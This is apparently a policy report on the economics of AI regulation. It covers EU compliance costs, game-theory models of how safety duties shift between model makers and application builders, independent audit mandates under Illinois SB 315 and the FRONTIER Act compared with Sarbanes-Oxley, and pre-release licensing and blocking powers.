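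Fines have also become lighter for mid-caps. The maximum for breaking the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small companies and now mid-caps. Our company could therefore be fined at most €60,000, less than a third of CEPS's lowest estimate for setting up a quality management system. Regulators can also take a product off the market, which would cost this company all its revenue. If fines were the only penalty, ignoring the law might be cheaper than obeying it.

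*What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), by the app developers' trade group ACT, welcomes these changes but says gaps remain. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls them "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only gained time. Mills likewise writes that moving the deadline left the cost unchanged.

This criticism is right that the requirements are mostly unchanged, but it understates the value of a delay. A company that had not yet started permanently avoids 16 months of maintenance costs, or about €95,000 at CEPS's rate. If it can earn 8% a year on its money, paying €330,000 for a quality management system 16 months later is worth another €32,000. A company that prepared early gains much less. Consumer groups and other critics warned the Commission that slowing down could discourage companies from investing in compliance, and the Omnibus gives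 companies a reason to wait next time.

### When AI does the paperwork

The delay could be worth more if compliance gets cheaper in the meantime. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that AI systems will increasingly be able to test other AI systems, write the required reports, watch for incidents and notify regulators.

Automation would help small companies most, because so much of their burden is fixed. If it cut fixed costs by three quarters, the amount the imaginary company had to recover from each customer would fall from €3,590 to about €900, while the amount for the rival with 5,000 customers would fall from €72 to €18. The small company's disadvantage would shrink from about €3,520 per customer to about €880.

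Other costs would remain. An AI system can write up a test showing that a hiring tool ranks women too low, but the company still has to fix the tool, perhaps by collecting better data or giving up a profitable feature. The employer still has to pay a recruiter to oversee the rankings, as long as the law requires a person to do it. O'Keefe and Frazier expect these costs to be larger than the law professor Paul Ohm does. He predicts that the burden of compliance will nearly disappear. O'Keefe and Frazier also say that regulators will need to automate their own work.

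They propose "automatability triggers", under which a rule would take effect only once AI had cut the cost of complying below a set level. Legislators could then pass a rule early without imposing its full cost on small companies. Deciding when costs have fallen far enough is difficult, because the companies the rule would cover have an interest in saying that compliance is still expensive, while companies that sell compliance software have an interest in saying that it is cheap. Until someone decides, the people the rule is meant to protect bear the risk.

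The Commission originally proposed something similar for the high-risk rules, which would have started once standards and guidance were available, or on a final date at the latest. The final law uses fixed dates instead, so companies know when the duties begin, but they will have to comply in December 2027 even if the standards are late again.

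## Duties on model makers or on application builders: what formal models predict

The company that builds an AI application and the company that supplies its model share the work of making the application safe. Legislators can put duties on the model maker, the application builder, or both, and a company that escapes a duty may respond by doing less safety work. Nobody has measured this response to an AI law. Researchers have studied it with game theory, in which each company chooses its most profitable action while anticipating how the others will react, so the results below depend on each formal model's assumptions.

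### Two companies and one product

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, study a maker of general-purpose models and a specialist builder. The builder might sell software that summarizes doctors' notes. Both can invest in the product's performance and in its safety, meaning anything that makes harm less likely or less severe.

The regulator first announces a minimum safety level for one or both companies. The companies then agree on how to split the revenue. Next, the model maker invests, and the builder sees the result and adds to it. Finally, the product earns revenue, which rises with both performance and safety. If either company walks away, both earn nothing.

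In an earlier version, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), Laufer and colleagues work through a simple case in which only safety matters. The profits are

model maker: δrβ₀₁ − c₀β₀²

builder: (1 − δ)rβ₀₁ − c₁(β₀₁ − β₀)²,

where β₀ is the level of safety the model maker reaches, β₀₁ is the final level, δ is the model maker's share of revenue, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the two companies' costs.

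In the following illustration, each point of safety adds $1 million to revenue, which the companies split equally. Adding x points costs either company (x²/100) million dollars, so the first 10 points cost $1 million and the next 10 cost $3 million.

Without a rule, the builder adds points until the next one would cost more than the $500,000 it brings in. It therefore adds 25 points, whatever level it starts from, and the model maker also adds 25. The product reaches 50 points and earns $50 million. Each company spends $6.25 million and makes a profit of $18.75 million.

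### How a weak rule lowers safety

Now suppose the law requires the builder's product to have at least 40 points of safety. If the model maker contributes none, the builder has to supply all 40, which costs $16 million. The builder's half of the revenue is $20 million, so it still makes $4 million and stays in business. The model maker also gets $20 million, more than it made before, without spending anything. It therefore stops investing, and safety falls from 50 points to 40.

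The model maker could not have done this without the rule, because the builder would have added only its usual 25 points, leaving the model maker with $12.5 million. The legal minimum guarantees that the builder will do the work.

| Rule | Model maker adds | Builder adds | Final safety | Model maker's profit | Builder's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | $18.75 million | $18.75 million |
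| Builder must reach 30 | 25 | 25 | 50 | $18.75 million | $18.75 million |
| Builder must reach 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | $20 million | $4 million |
| Builder must reach 60 | 5 | 55 | 60 | $29.7 million | $0 |
| Model maker must reach 50 | 50 | 25 | 75 | $12.5 million | $31.25 million |
| Model maker must reach 50, builder 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | $25 million | $25 million |

In this example, a minimum for the builder lowers safety if it is between 37.5 and 50 points. A lower minimum has no effect, because the model maker would lose too much revenue by stopping. The harmful range grows with the model maker's share of revenue, from 45 to 50 points at a 20% share to about 30 to 50 points at an 80% share.

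A minimum of 60 points raises safety, but the builder loses its whole profit of $18.75 million, while the model maker earns about $11 million more than before. The model maker adds just enough for the builder to break even and keeps the rest of the gain.

These figures assume a fixed revenue split, but the companies might renegotiate it. Laufer and colleagues consider a minimum equivalent to 49 points and let the companies choose the split that maximizes their joint profit. The model maker then takes about 88% of the revenue, the builder makes no profit, and safety still falls to 49. In simulations, other common bargaining rules also led to lower safety.

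Laufer and colleagues prove that some harmful minimum exists for a broad class of cases with costs of this shape, as long as the market already rewards some investment in both safety and performance. The proof also covers cases where working on safety makes performance somewhat more expensive. It does not show that legislators are likely to choose a harmful minimum, and Laufer and colleagues note that the range of harmful minimums can be narrow. In their model, safety never falls when the rule applies only to the model maker.

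The result also depends on customers paying for safety. If they paid nothing for it, neither company in the simple case would invest in safety without a rule, so no minimum could reduce it. The model therefore fits harms that customers notice, such as an error in a patient's notes, better than a cyberattack on strangers.

### When both companies gain from a rule

In the last row of the table, safety is highest and both companies earn more than they would without a rule. Each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only half of the revenue, so without a rule both invest too little. Their combined earnings would be highest if each added 50 points of safety. But even if the builder had promised to add 50, it would earn more by adding only 25 once the model maker had added its 50. The rule removes this option, so the model maker can invest without the risk that the builder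 will cut back.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation. Another explanation would be that these companies want to burden smaller rivals, as critics have said of Anthropic. The model can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations because it includes no rival model makers.

The companies might also solve the problem with a contract that requires each to do a certain amount of safety work. Laufer and colleagues accept that more elaborate contracts could be better for both companies than a simple revenue split. A contract that requires safety work would be effective only if each company could check the other's efforts, which is difficult when a model maker keeps its training methods secret.

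The regulator also needs to know a lot to set the right minimums. In the example, a minimum of 40 points for the builder is harmful, while minimums of 50 for the model maker and 100 for the builder help everyone. At minimums of 100 and 200, neither company would make any profit, and above those levels they would drop the product.

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (2026), Laufer compares regulating only application builders to making restaurants inspect every ingredient while putting no duties on their suppliers. He argues for duties on both model makers and application builders. The EU already puts duties on both, but they cover different risks. A model maker can reduce the risk of biological attacks without addressing bias in hiring, so the maker of a hiring tool could still have to deal with bias in the model.

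### Access fees and competing builders

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one model maker that serves several competing builders and finds that weak rules do not lower safety. In its example, the builders are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

The model maker first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then negotiates an access fee, decides how much safety training to add, and chooses how much to sell. The agencies bear the cost of accidents, such as fines and damage to their reputation. The model maker bears none of this cost directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

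Suppose each agency wants its chatbot to have the equivalent of 1,000 safety-training examples, because further examples would cost more than the accidents they prevent. The agency adds 600 if the model maker supplies 400, and 900 if the model maker supplies only 100. A legal minimum of 800 changes nothing, because the agencies would exceed it anyway. A minimum of 1,500 raises safety, and the model maker invests at least as much as before.

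Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' results to their cost assumptions and their simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The cost assumptions alone could explain much of the difference. In the earlier example, the builder adds 25 points whatever level it starts from, so a model maker that does less leaves the product less safe unless a rule makes the builder make up the shortfall. Tsoy's agencies make up the shortfall without a rule, so a weak minimum gives the model maker no new opportunity to do less.

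The access fee also spreads the cost of a rule. Suppose access to the model is worth $10 million a year to an agency, and the model maker can bargain for 40% of that, or $4 million, on top of computing costs. A new duty costs the agency $1 million a year more than the agency saves from fewer accidents. Access is now worth $9 million, and the fee falls to $3.6 million. The model maker therefore bears 40% of the net cost, even though the law puts the whole duty on the agency.

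A duty on the model maker affects the fee differently. The company has already spent the money when it negotiates, so it can raise the fee only if the agencies gain from the extra safety, not just because its costs have risen. Suppose $1 million of extra training saves five agencies $400,000 each. The model maker recovers 40% of the $2 million through the fee, or $800,000, and loses $200,000. It would not do this training voluntarily, although the industry would gain $1 million. A moderate rule for the model maker can therefore raise the industry's total profit.

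The calculation above assumes that the model maker charges a subscription. If it charges for each token instead, a higher fee raises an agency's cost for every sale and loses it business to rivals, so the agency bargains harder. With five agencies that sell fairly similar services (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the model maker would recover only about $570,000 of its $1 million and have even less reason to invest in safety.

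Audits of the model maker may shift costs without making products safer. If each agency wants 1,000 training examples in total and an audit forces the model maker to supply 700 instead of 400, each agency adds 300 instead of 600 and the total doesn't change. Safety rises only if the model maker supplies more than the 1,000 the agencies would have wanted on their own. The audit could still save money, because the model maker's training benefits all of its customers.

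Higher fines for accidents increase total safety investment in the model but reduce profits. Subsidies for safety work can raise both, at the taxpayer's expense. Fines or minimum standards that are too strict could drive the model maker out of the market or lead agencies to stop using AI.

Competing agencies each spend more on safety than would maximize their combined profit, partly because a safer chatbot takes customers from rivals. But competition also reduces profits, so each agency has less to gain from preventing accidents.

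Tsoy assumes that the agencies are alike and that regulators enforce the rules perfectly. He also excludes catastrophic risks, so his results offer little evidence about laws like California's SB 53.

### Competition policy and compute subsidies

Governments can also influence builders by changing how they compete or by making computing cheaper. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, a model maker sets one price for fine-tuning, which adapts its model to a builder's data, and another for each use of the adapted model. Two rival builders decide how much data to use, which determines the quality of their products, and then set their own prices.

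Rules that make prices easier to compare push application builders to charge less. A builder with a smaller margin gains less from improving its product, so it may do less fine-tuning. Consumers lose overall when fine-tuning is cheap, because the drop in quality outweighs the lower prices, but they gain overall when it is expensive. Rules that strengthen competition on quality, such as a ban on exaggerated claims about AI products, always help consumers in this model.

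A subsidy for the computing used in fine-tuning also helps consumers, but their gain exceeds the public cost only when computing and data preparation are fairly cheap. The model maker always profits from the subsidy. It lowers the price of fine-tuning, so builders improve their products and demand rises, which lets the model maker charge more for each use of the model.

A subsidy for the model maker's computing costs can leave the builders worse off. With the strength of both price and quality competition set at 1 in the formal model's equations, a subsidy that halves the computing cost raises the builders' profits by about 6% if fine-tuning costs the model maker as much in computing as it costs the builder in data preparation. If computing costs eight times as much as data preparation, the same subsidy lowers their profits by about 2%. A rule that made fine-tuning more expensive would have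 the opposite effect, hurting the model maker and consumers but sometimes helping the builders.

These results concern quality in general, and they apply to safety only if buyers can judge how safe a product is and choose accordingly. Buyers often can't tell in advance how frequently an AI system will make mistakes.

### Compute prices in a race between developers

Cheaper computing could also make AI more dangerous. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a race between developers who simultaneously buy computing and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance makes a developer more likely to win, and spending more on safety makes it less likely to cause a disaster. The winner gets a prize if there is no disaster. If there is one, every developer suffers a loss.

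For each developer,

performance = B × (compute spent on performance)^β

odds of safety = A × (compute spent on safety)^α × performance^(−θ).

Here A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power. The crucial parameter, θ, measures how much harder a more capable model is to make safe. If θ is 1, a 10% rise in performance lowers the odds of safety by about 9% unless the developer spends more on safety.

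When the developers are identical, a higher price for computing makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and each of two developers has a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster (odds of 9 to 1), so the chance that neither causes one is 81%. Suppose also, for simplicity, that a price rise leads both to halve their computing but not to change how they divide it between safety and performance. If θ is 1.5, the chance that neither causes a disaster rises to about 84%. If θ is 0.5, it falls to about 78%, because the cut in safety work raises the risk more than the cut in performance lowers it.

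Nobody knows the value of θ for the most advanced models. Jensen and colleagues cite Bai and colleagues (2022), who found that helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as language models grew. This gives some reason to think α and β are close, which would put the dividing line near 1, but it does not show which side of the line θ falls on.

Subsidizing only one developer can also reduce or increase the danger. A very large subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because the other developers can no longer compete and the favored one can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy may make the race more dangerous, even if the favored developer is somewhat more cautious than its rivals, because the rivals may cut their safety spending to keep up.

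The equations were too complex to solve exactly, so Jensen and colleagues tested their claims by computer at selected values. The claims held in those tests but have not been proved. The model also fixes the size of the prize and doesn't let developers enter or leave the race. If better performance were valuable in itself, a heavily subsidized developer might keep pursuing it even without serious rivals.

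### Where the models conflict

Laufer et al. and Tsoy agree that a model maker may invest too little in safety because it gets only part of the benefit. They disagree about what happens when a regulator intervenes.

| Rule | Laufer and colleagues | Tsoy |
|---|---|---|
| Weak minimum for builders | Can lower safety | No effect |
| Stronger minimum for builders | Raises safety, can eliminate builders' profits | Raises safety, model maker shares the cost through lower fees |
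| Higher minimum for the model maker | Raises safety | Raises safety only above the level builders would choose themselves |

The formal models predict different responses from builders when the underlying AI model gets safer. A medical software company that behaved like the builder in Laufer and colleagues' model would keep testing as much as before, while one that behaved like Tsoy's agencies would cut its testing by as much as the AI model had improved. Researchers could test these predictions by comparing builders' spending on tests before and after they switch to a safer AI model, but they would need access to the companies' internal records.

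Researchers could run another test when Europe's duties for hiring tools start in December 2027. They could measure bias in the leading models on hiring tasks and on similar tasks that the duties don't cover, such as ranking entries in a writing contest. If model makers leave more of the work of reducing bias to builders, progress on hiring tasks should slow relative to the other tasks. The test would work best if researchers began measuring well before the duties apply, since model makers may adjust early.

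To test the predictions about fees, researchers would need the contracts between model makers and builders. Public price lists show what small customers pay per token, but large customers may negotiate private discounts. To test the model of the race, researchers would need to know how developers divide their computing between safety and performance, and how that division shifts when computing prices change. They could estimate θ by measuring how much more safety work developers need to keep a model's failure rate constant as it becomes more capable.

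## Illinois and federal proposals: paying for outside audits of frontier developers

Illinois requires large developers to hire an outside evaluator, while California and New York only require them to explain how they use outside evaluators. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden, describes SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers.

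Most of Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, closely follows the other two states' laws. Its audit requirement applies only to large frontier developers, which it defines the same way those laws do.

### What the Illinois auditor checks

From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days to hire one. If its revenue first passed $500 million in 2029, it would need an auditor by about the start of April 2030.

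The auditor checks whether the developer has published and followed its safety framework, issued its transparency reports, sent the state its risk summaries and avoided misleading statements. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the managers responsible for safety have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

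The auditor does not have to test a model or decide whether the framework is good enough. A developer can therefore make the audit cheaper by promising less. One that promises "appropriate" tests for biological risks will pass more easily than one that promises 500 hours of tests by outside biologists.

A developer that fails to get an audit faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The attorney general might also treat the missing report as a separate violation. Large developers must also pay the state a pro rata share of the cost of administering the law, so they pay for both the regulator and the auditor.

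### The federal proposals

Six members of Congress from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026, and the House sent it to committee the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Under the bill, large developers would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Very large developers would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their precautions against catastrophic risk are adequate. This organization would work continuously and report at least every six months.

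Anthropic's draft bill also requires outside evaluators. Stanciuc reports that they would register with the Commerce Department, but Hashim notes that they could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them.

| | Illinois | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: verification | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider judges | Compliance and internal controls | Compliance and internal controls | Whether precautions are adequate | Models and company practices |
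| Who qualifies the outsider | No licensing body; the law requires competence | No licensing body; the law requires competence | Commerce Department | The evaluator itself |
| Who chooses | Developer | Developer | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer |
| Who pays | Developer | Developer | Not stated, presumably the developer | Developer may pay |

The FRONTIER Act's size tests look at the previous three years. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over that period. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A laboratory that earns $20 million a year and spends $400 million a year on AI would need an audit under this bill but not in Illinois. A company that earns $600 million a year and spends $200 million on AI would need one in Illinois but not under the federal bill. (Both must also have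 a model above 10^26 FLOP.)

The federal fines are much higher, at up to $1 million per violation per day. A developer that went a month without a required auditor could owe $30 million.

### What an audit costs

No developer has yet had an audit under SB 315, and no price for one is public. The table gives an example for a single yearly audit, and all its quantities are assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
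|---|---|---|
| Auditor's fee | Five auditors for four months at $50,000 each per month | $1,000,000 |
| Developer's staff time | The equivalent of three full-time staff at $400,000 each | $1,200,000 |
| Secure access | Rooms, locked-down computers and supervision | $200,000 |
| Computing | Repeating some tests, 10 billion tokens at $10 per million | $100,000 |
| Total | | $2,500,000 |

This would be 0.5% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.025% for one that earns $10 billion. As with other fixed costs, the owners would probably bear most of it.

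The developer has some control over the audit fee because SB 315 lets it restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to work on its premises. These restrictions protect trade secrets, but they also slow the auditors down. If the work took 50% longer, the fee in the example would rise to $1.5 million, which a developer with something to hide might be willing to pay.

Delaying a release could cost far more than all of this. At the $100 million a month assumed earlier for a new model, a one-week delay would cost or postpone about $23 million in sales. The Illinois audit avoids this cost because it happens once a year and no release has to wait for it. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would not approve releases either, but they would have to alert the government to an imminent catastrophic risk, and the government could then block the model.

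### Will developers choose the easiest auditor?

Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicting that under Anthropic's draft, auditors will compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Bullock does not object to federal regulation in general. His *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, though he opposed the draft's preemption of state laws.

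A company that buys an audit only because the law requires one may just want the certificate, rather than a thorough audit. Suppose one auditor charges $1 million and usually finds problems that cost $3 million to fix, while another charges $600,000 and rarely finds any. Hiring the second would usually save the company $3.4 million. Careful auditors would have to lower their standards or lose customers.

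Illinois, the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit and Anthropic's draft all prohibit the developer from making payment depend on the audit's result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. If an auditor makes a $200,000 profit each year from a client and expects to keep it for ten years, the relationship is worth about $2 million. A critical report that raised the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points would cost the auditor $800,000 on average, four times its profit from that year's audit.

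Illinois and the FRONTIER Act also prohibit developers and their auditors from having a financial interest in each other. But an auditor with no shares in a developer can still depend on it for most of its income, which is more likely when there are only a few potential clients. Mowshowitz adds that under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

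Reputation gives developers and auditors a reason to favor strict audits. A developer that wants to reassure hospitals or banks gains little from a report that nobody trusts, and in Illinois the lead auditor has to sign the report. How much this helps depends on whether customers can tell a strict auditor from a lenient one, which is hard when the developer has redacted the report.

The threat of losing a license would also give auditors a strong reason to report problems. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would revoke a verifier's license if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate precautions, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. The bill weakens this incentive by making verifiers immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. Immunity should make verification cheaper, because verifiers would need less insurance,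 but victims would have one fewer company to sue.

Anthropic's Anthony Cimino said in response to the criticism that the company would make it clearer that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators. Hashim reports in *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* that some people are already discussing state accreditation of auditors. If several states accredited auditors, the auditors could face several sets of fees, which they would try to recover from developers.

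### Public evaluators or a levy

A government could do the evaluations itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) critiques a proposal that relies on private assessors. It argues that government evaluators could be faster and more independent because there are only about five frontier laboratories. Taxpayers would then pay the evaluators, but developers would still pay for their own staff, secure access and computing, which account for $1.5 million of the $2.5 million in the example.

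Taxpayers may not want to pay for enough government evaluators. The same critique notes that a deadline in the proposal would let developers release a model if the evaluators had not finished in time. Understaffing the agency would then save taxpayers money and spare developers a delay, but expose the public to more risk.

Under a levy, developers would still pay for audits but would no longer choose their auditors. Each developer would pay into a fund, which the regulator would use to hire the auditors. Illinois already collects a pro rata fee to cover the running of its law, so it would not need an entirely new system. As with New York's fee, smaller companies would pay much less under a levy based on revenue than under a flat one.

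There is good experimental evidence that changing how auditors are chosen and paid can make their reports more accurate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly assigned some plants to a different system. These plants did not choose their auditors, a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and a second team rechecked some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

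The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the payment system. Smoke from a chimney is also easier to recheck than a company's claim that it took a risk seriously.

### The precedent of Sarbanes-Oxley

Supporters and critics of AI audits often compare them to financial audits. *The best AI bill Congress hasn’t introduced yet*, a post about the June draft of what became the FRONTIER Act, compares the draft's audits to those under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and warns that the AI audits could turn into box-checking.

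Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Section 404 requires managers of listed companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting, and requires an outside auditor to check those controls. This audit resembles the Illinois one, which also mainly checks whether a company follows its own procedures.

The rule took effect in late 2004 for American companies with a public float, the value of shares held by outside investors, of at least $75 million. Smaller companies got more time. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared companies on either side of this line. Because some had kept their float low to stay below it, he used their float in 2002, before they had much reason to manage it. Section 404 roughly doubled the audit fees of small companies that had to comply. It made their reported earnings more conservative,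 as Congress had hoped, but on balance it lowered their market value. This fall in value is direct evidence that shareholders bore much of the cost.

Small companies also paid far more relative to their revenue. The US Government Accountability Office (2006) reported that in 2004, companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, compared with $0.13 for companies worth more than $1 billion.

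Auditor fees were only part of the cost of Section 404. Financial Executives International, an association of corporate finance officers, surveyed 217 companies in 2005 with average revenue of $5 billion. They reported an average first-year cost of $4.36 million, of which $1.30 million went to the auditor, $1.34 million to internal work and $1.72 million to other outside help and software. These companies had an interest in making the rule look expensive. If AI audits followed the same pattern, a $1 million audit fee would imply a total cost of about $3.4 million.

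The costs fell with experience and simpler rules. A study by the Securities and Exchange Commission (2009) found that the average yearly cost for companies subject to the auditor's check dropped from $2.87 million to $2.33 million after regulators let auditors concentrate on the most serious risks. Cost estimates based on the first year of AI audits could therefore be too high for later years.

### Staying below the line

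Some small companies made substantial changes to avoid Section 404. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that companies below the exemption threshold invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and published more bad news, which can all hold down a company's market value.

The Illinois revenue threshold gives developers a much weaker incentive to stay small than Section 404 did. Suppose a company earns 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of revenue. Giving up $12.5 million in revenue would cost it $2.5 million, the same as the audit in the example. Only a company that expected revenue between $500 million and $512.5 million would save money by staying below the threshold, and a fast-growing AI company would pass through that range in a few weeks. The companies that avoided Section 404 were mostly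 much smaller and could stay below its threshold for years.

In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies below $75 million from having an outside auditor check their controls, though their managers must still assess those controls. In 2012 it exempted most newly listed companies for up to five years, and in 2020 regulators also exempted many companies with revenue below $100 million.

Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*, estimated that the exemption saved small companies $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. But some of these companies failed to find and fix weak controls, which reduced their earnings by an estimated $719 million. If these estimates are right, the exemption cost shareholders more than it saved them.

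The comparison with AI is least reassuring on the question of who bears the losses when an audit is skipped. Shareholders of a small listed company pay for its audit and suffer most of the losses if it doesn't happen. When an AI developer skips an audit, its shareholders save the money, but the losses may fall on victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon who have no connection to the company.

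### Too few qualified evaluators

Listed companies already had financial auditors when Section 404 took effect. AI safety evaluation is a much younger field, and the same few organizations work with several developers.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it was giving employee-like access to a six-person team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

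The prices of these arrangements are not public. If each member of the METR team cost $400,000 a year, the total would be $2.4 million, but Anthropic may not be the one paying it. In earlier evaluations, METR accepted free access and computing credits from AI companies but no payment, so philanthropic donors paid for the staff who checked some of the world's most valuable companies. A legal duty to hire auditors could shift that cost to the developers' owners, or donors could end up paying for audits that the law requires of developers.

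Suppose evaluators have enough staff for six audits a year and eight developers each need one. The developers would bid up the fee. A $5 million fee would equal 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales and 0.05% for one with $10 billion. Most of the increase would go to evaluators and their employees without making the audits more thorough. The largest developers could also sign long contracts in advance or hire away the evaluators' best people.

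A shortage of evaluators would favor the largest developers over the smallest ones the law covers. Start-ups below the size thresholds would not need an audit, but some might want one to win a cautious customer and would have to compete for the same evaluators. Foreign developers could have more trouble than American ones. A large Chinese company with a covered model would have to find an evaluator willing to inspect confidential material at the company's offices, and the Chinese government would have to let that evaluator in.

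The rule against financial ties also reduces the supply of auditors. A large accounting firm has the staff to audit several developers, but it might not be eligible to audit any developer whose models it sells to its clients on commission.

Licensing would further reduce the supply of AI evaluators, at least at first. After Sarbanes-Oxley created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, more than 600 small audit firms left that market (DeFond and Lennox, 2011, *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*). The firms that left tended to be of lower quality than those that stayed. A licensing system for AI evaluators might likewise produce better audits from fewer firms, at higher prices.

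The FRONTIER Act has provisions meant to limit the problem. Very large developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the first licensed verifier had capacity to take on a client, and verifiers could subcontract parts of the work to specialists. But the one-year period would start for every very large developer as soon as one verifier was available, even if it could serve only one of them. The Government Accountability Office would report each year on the number of licensed verifiers, their capacity and the barriers to entry, which could help Congress judge whether to change the rules.

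## Licensing: approval before release and the cost of waiting

Under a licensing system, the developer bears the cost of waiting for approval even if the model turns out to be safe, whereas an outside audit can find problems without delaying a launch. No American law requires such approval for AI, but several federal proposals would let the government stop a model, and some would require testing before release.

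### From notice to approval

The mildest measure is an executive order, signed by President Trump on 2 June 2026, that asks companies to voluntarily submit frontier models for government review 30 days before full public release (Burg and Worcester, 2026, *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*). A company that would have spent those 30 days on its own final tests loses nothing by taking part.

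A stricter option is to let the government block a model. Under the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October, the Commerce Department would have to present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to block the model (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). The danger would have to be imminent and meet the threshold in the state laws (more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured). The FRONTIER Act has the same requirements but would let the Secretary of Commerce act without going to court first.

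The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power. It would also require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Developers cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded, so this requirement might rule out open-weight releases of the models it covers.

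In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared AI models to aircraft. He proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. Aviation law is stricter because a manufacturer needs a certificate for a new design before putting the aircraft into service, while Amodei did not propose requiring a certificate for release.

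| Proposal | Before release | Who can stop the model |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Voluntary government review | Nobody under the order |
| Anthropic's October draft | No approval needed | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| FRONTIER Act | Transparency report | Secretary of Commerce |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Compliance with a federal testing program | Deployment is illegal without compliance |
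| Amodei's June essay | Third-party tests for four dangers | Government |
| US drug law, for comparison | Official approval | Food and Drug Administration |

The Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would cover models above 10^26 FLOP and have the Department of Energy run the program. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026.

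### Who bears the cost while officials decide

If the government can only block models already on sale, potential victims bear the harm when an agency is slow or understaffed. Requiring approval before release shifts the burden of delay to the developer and its customers, because the model stays off the market until officials act. Suppose developers release 20 models a year and one of them is dangerous. A 60-day approval process would delay all 20, for a total of 1,200 days. A blocking power would delay only the dangerous one, if officials could identify it in time.

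Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, renewable if the Secretary made a new finding of danger. A model that earns $100 million a month would lose about $440 million in sales over the combined 135 days. Breaking an order would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day, and willful violations would be crimes, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The maximum fine is three times the daily sales of a model that earns $100 million a month, but less than a third of the daily sales of one that earns $1 billion a month.

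The bill's company-size thresholds for audits do not apply to these orders. A laboratory with one product and almost no revenue could have that product suspended if it took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, while a large company could rely on revenue from its other products.

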